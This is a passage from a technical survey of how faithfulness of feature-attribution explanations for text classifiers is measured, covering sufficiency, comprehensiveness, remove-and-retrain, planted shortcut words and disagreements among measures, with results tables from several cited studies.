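The class stays fixed at the model's prediction for the full text, even if that prediction was wrong, so the calculation uses no human judgment.

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive. It gives 0.85 with only the picked words and 0.40 with only the rest. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Sufficiency should be low and comprehensiveness high, so this explanation does well on both. A negative comprehensiveness would mean the model was more confident without the picked words, which counts against the explanation.

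Papers don't use the names "sufficiency" and "comprehensiveness" consistently. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. Sun counts changed predictions instead of lost confidence, so with two classes, a drop from 0.90 to 0.55 wouldn't count, but a drop to 0.45 would count fully. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) even treats low comprehensiveness as good.

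For methods that score every word, the result also depends on how many of the top words count as picked. DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, while Tropeano and colleagues use five steps from 10% to 50%.

DeYoung and colleagues' results show how far these measures can depart from agreement with people:

| Dataset | Source of word scores | Agreement (AUPRC) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
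|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Film reviews | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Film reviews | random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| CoS-E | attention | 0.606 | 0.080 | 0.217 |
| CoS-E | LIME | 0.544 | 0.223 | 0.143 |
| CoS-E | random | 0.594 | 0.072 | 0.224 |

On CoS-E, LIME agrees with the human rationales less than random scores do, but its comprehensiveness is three times as high as theirs. LIME has an advantage on comprehensiveness because both work by hiding words.

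Comprehensiveness can also be unfair to a correct explanation when the evidence is redundant, as in the Wikipedia comment with two insults.

DeYoung and colleagues don't apply the two measures to systems with a selector and a predictor, which they regard as inherently faithful. The measures would be awkward to apply to the beer systems anyway, because a beer predictor is trained only on small selections. A full review is unlike its training inputs, so m(x) would mean little.

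### Texts the model has never seen

Ordinary classifiers have the opposite problem, since they train on full texts and the tests give them fragments. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness shows how much this matters:

comprehensiveness − sufficiency = m(r) − m(x∖r).

In the example, this is 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45. The model's confidence in the real review cancels out, so the combined score depends only on two artificial texts.

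Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how such inputs affect image classifiers. When they blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph, a trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

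The *out-of-distribution problem* is that the altered inputs don't resemble the training data, so a drop in confidence may reflect their strangeness more than the loss of evidence. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this usual complaint needs a better argument. They point out that, for one particular trained model, the output clearly changed because someone replaced the words, so the important question is where the new output comes from.

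Hase and colleagues imagine a BERT model that has learned to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a mask marker and compares the model's outputs before and after. The marker never appeared in the sentiment data, so the model's output for it depends largely on the initial weights, the random seed and other training settings, which therefore affect every word's importance score. Readers expect this score to reflect what the model learned from data, and Hase and colleagues call a score *socially misaligned* when it reflects something else.

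They also tested five ways of removing words, using ten copies each of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on two datasets. Every method removed the same random words, so any difference in accuracy came from how it removed them. Blocking the model's attention to the words and replacing them with mask markers did the least damage. Replacing embeddings with zeros cost BERT up to 10.45 points more accuracy than mask markers on film-review sentences. (The beer selectors use zeros too, but their predictors learn from such inputs from the start.)

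*ICE* (2026) also finds that, for language models, faithfulness results depend on how researchers alter the text. It warns that filling the gaps with realistic words can cause the opposite error. The new words may carry some of the same evidence, so the prediction stays the same and the explanation looks less faithful than it is.

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues add a copy of every training text that has the same label but keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. This *counterfactual training* lowered ordinary test accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but it raised accuracy by up to 22.9 points on test texts with words removed at random.

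It also changed the faithfulness scores. The table gives sufficiency, multiplied by 100, on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another:

| Method | Ordinary training | Counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 |

Anchors looks for words that nearly always preserve the prediction, whatever happens to the other words. It beats LIME on ordinary models but loses to it on models trained on text with gaps, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in either case. The two rankings describe different models, so both may be right, but a ranking from models trained without gaps may not hold for models trained with them.

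Random search tries many random sets of words, typically using up to 1,000 runs of the model, and keeps the set with the best score. It had better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons. Hase and colleagues conclude that researchers should search for good explanations directly, and they offer a more efficient search. But a method that picks words by their sufficiency will score well on sufficiency, so its score is not independent evidence that the explanation is faithful.

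Counterfactual training can't help someone who has to explain a finished model, but developers can plan for it before they train a new one. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a language model that learned by filling in masked words, so a masked position is a familiar input. They trained it on more than a trillion words and word fragments, which suggests that the approach is practical for large models. This training makes a deletion test easier to interpret, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanations will pass.

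### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different remedy, *remove and retrain*, or ROAR:

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, such as 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A large drop suggests that the method found important pixels.

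The new network has learned from images with the same kind of gaps, so a drop in accuracy can't be due to the gaps being unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues showed the difference retraining makes on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They tested the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed 75% of the features and started on the informative ones.

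On three large image datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third basic method did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better.

ROAR requires considerable computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods at several levels of removal and trained five networks for every combination, which took well over a thousand training runs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR only on a set of small images for this reason.

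Retraining also changes what the test measures. The explanation describes the original network, but the test measures the accuracy of a new one, which can learn to use evidence that the original ignored. Hooker and colleagues argue that when accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely also informative to the original network. That is plausible for networks of the same design trained on the same data, but ROAR checks it only indirectly.

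Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give a simple case where ROAR fails. An input has two random bits, and the label copies the first. Half the models rely on the first bit and half on the second. An accurate explanation selects whichever bit the model uses, so half the time ROAR removes the second bit, and a retrained model can still predict the label perfectly. If an explanation always selects the first bit, ROAR removes the only bit that predicts the label every time. That explanation gets the better score even though it contains no information about the model.

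The same thing happened with real images. Song and colleagues blurred the maps from explanation methods without using the model or the image. Blurring can't add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. One reason is that blurring the maps leads ROAR to remove connected patches, and this destroys more of an object than removing scattered pixels. On bird photographs, a retrained network had 71% accuracy after random pixels making up half of each image were removed, but 28% after a random rectangle of the same size was removed. Subset precision has a similar bias towards neighbouring words on the beer reviews.

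### Planting a word that the model must use

Instead of removing words, researchers can add one whose importance they know. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with film-review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments. They added examples containing invented words that determined the label, which made each dataset 20% larger. They used three kinds of shortcut:

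- **One word.** One invented word means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **A word in context.** The same words count only if a third invented word also appears.
- **An ordered pair.** Both words appear, and their order determines the label.

They then checked that the model had learned the shortcut. On new examples with planted words, models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained only on the original data were 50% accurate, as expected from guessing. Nothing else in those examples predicted the label, so the successful models must have used the planted words.

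Bastings and colleagues scored explanations with the formula for subset precision, using planted words in place of annotations and setting *k* to the number of words in the shortcut. The results for film-review sentences are:

| Method | LSTM: one word | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one word | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 95% | 50% | 51% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
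| Gradient × input | 100% | 76% | 92% | 29% | 58% | 31% |
| LIME | 100% | 84% | 85% | 98% | 88% | 77% |

The best method for one of the two networks, an LSTM and BERT, is the worst for the other. An LSTM is a recurrent network, an older design than BERT. *Gradient size* uses the length of the gradient for each word's embedding, and *gradient × input* multiplies that gradient by the embedding.

Small changes in settings matter as much. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the components of the gradient instead of taking its length, precision in finding a single planted word with BERT fell from 99% to 41–43%. Integrated gradients found that word between 29% and 81% of the time, depending on the settings. This weakens studies that treat integrated gradients as a record of what a model used, such as Prasad and colleagues' comparison with human expectations. All these results come from one training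 run per model, so small differences between methods may be noise.

Success on a planted word may not carry over to natural features. The planted words are new to the model and predict the label perfectly, whereas a beer rating probably depends on many ordinary words that each provide a little evidence. Even with planted words, Bastings and colleagues got uneven results. With the LSTM, gradient × input found a single planted word every time on full film reviews, but its precision fell to 35% when the word indicated the label only in a particular context.

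A method could even pass by always picking the rarest word, without examining the model. Running the same method on the model that never learned the shortcut would expose this, because that model should give a faithful method no special reason to pick the planted word.

The known answer also isn't quite certain for the ordered pair. Bastings and colleagues note that the first planted word reveals the label, so a model might need little from the second. An explanation that included only the first word would then be largely right but still lose half the points.

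Planting could work well for beer selectors. Researchers could add an invented word to some reviews and make the rating depend on it alone. With one planted word and *k* = 10, precision could not exceed 10%, so they would instead count how often the selector picked the word. If the selector left it out and the predictor still got the rating right, the information must have come through the choice of the other words.

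### Do the tests favour the same methods?

DeYoung and colleagues found that LIME beat simple gradients on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness in all five datasets where the model used BERT. Bastings and colleagues found that, for BERT, gradient size beat LIME on most of the planted shortcuts, often by a wide margin. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the networks differ and the way of turning gradients into word scores may differ too. But someone choosing a method for BERT would draw opposite conclusions from the two papers.

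Sarpong and Commey (2026) also report, in their survey of explanation methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that evaluations on the same benchmarks have led to incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the measures in their review into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use.

### Higher scores for the same explanations

A good score is also weak evidence if researchers can raise it without improving the explanation. Hsia and colleagues did so by exploiting the fact that fragments are easy to recognize. They trained a second BERT model to tell whether a text is a full review, the picked words alone or the review without them. They then placed it in front of an ordinary classifier:

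- A full review goes to the classifier as usual.
- For picked words from a "positive" review, the system reports 100% confidence in "positive".
- For what remains of that review, it reports 0%.

On full reviews, the predictions and explanations stay the same. The comprehensiveness scores on film reviews do not:

| Source of picked words | Classifier alone | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
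| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Randomly chosen words score higher with the detector than LIME's words do without it. Sufficiency on film reviews improved much less, by 0.05 on average, because the classifier was already about 86% confident when given only the picked words. On BoolQ, the yes/no question set, LIME with the detector reached the best possible combined score.

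The experiment shows that the scores can change enormously while everything a user would encounter stays the same. It doesn't show that published scores are inflated, because nobody acting in good faith would build such a system. But a milder version of this effect could arise by accident. UNIREX, for example, trains its model to do well on both measures, and the model could do so partly by treating fragments differently from full texts.

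Counterfactual training wouldn't rule this out. It makes fragments familiar, but a model can still recognize them, and a developer who wanted a high score could still add a fragment detector.

### Three measures and three winners

Even without gaming or strange inputs, the measures can disagree because they ask for different things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for sufficiency, comprehensiveness and *infidelity*. Infidelity applies to explanations that give every feature a number. It treats these numbers as predictions of how far the model's score would fall if the features changed, and averages the squared errors:

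infidelity = E[ (φ · I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))² ],

where s is the model's score, φ the list of importance values and I a random change to the input. Lower is better.

Their example has four features and a score of 20 for the full input. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity averages over these four removals, while the other two measures use each explanation's top two features:

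| Explanation | Importance values | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation ranks first on one of the three tests. Infidelity ranks A above B, but sufficiency ranks B above both A and C. Comprehensiveness ranks C above B. Infidelity and comprehensiveness rank A and C differently.

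Explanation A exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is zero. But keeping only features 1 and 2 gives a score of just 1, because feature 1 contributes mostly in combination with other features, and a list of separate effects can't show that.

Shanklin and colleagues constructed this example, so it shows that such reversals are possible but not how common they are. Dividing all the scores by 20 turns them into valid probabilities and leaves the rankings unchanged, so the result doesn't depend on an unusual scale.

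They split each measure into three components to locate the disagreement. The *comparisons* are the altered inputs used to test the model. The *assessment* defines which response counts in the explanation's favour, and the *aggregation* combines the results into one number.

| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | only the picked words remain | the score should stay high | none needed, as there is one comparison |
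| Comprehensiveness | the picked words are missing | the score should fall | none needed, as there is one comparison |
| Infidelity | random changes to the input | the fall should match the explanation's prediction | average over the changes |

They describe eight measures in this way. ROAR doesn't fit, because it changes the model as well as the input.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures differ because an explanation can be interpreted in two ways. A list of ten words could mean that these words are enough for the prediction, which sufficiency tests, or that the prediction depends on them, which comprehensiveness tests. Either claim can be true while the other is false. More careful measurement can't settle which interpretation is right, and they argue that the explanation's intended use has to justify the choice.

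### Choosing a measure for a purpose

Their main example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. They examine a procedure by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in score among factors such as credit history, and names the factors with the largest shares.

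The notice is meant to show applicants where they fell short, which favours comparing them with a reference profile that would only just be approved. The procedure allows this, but the researchers' own example uses a much stronger applicant.

The purpose is less helpful when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit applications by 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally, giving each interacting factor 2, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and recent applications. But correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

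Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails in a different case, when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither seems to matter. Shanklin and colleagues do not choose between these rankings.

Someone who wants to read ten words of a beer review instead of the whole review should care about sufficiency. Someone who suspects that a model predicts aroma from taste should delete the taste words and see whether the predicted aroma rating changes. A method could do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Researchers who choose the measure after seeing the scores can usually find a use that favors the method that scored best, so their justification is more convincing if they give it beforehand.
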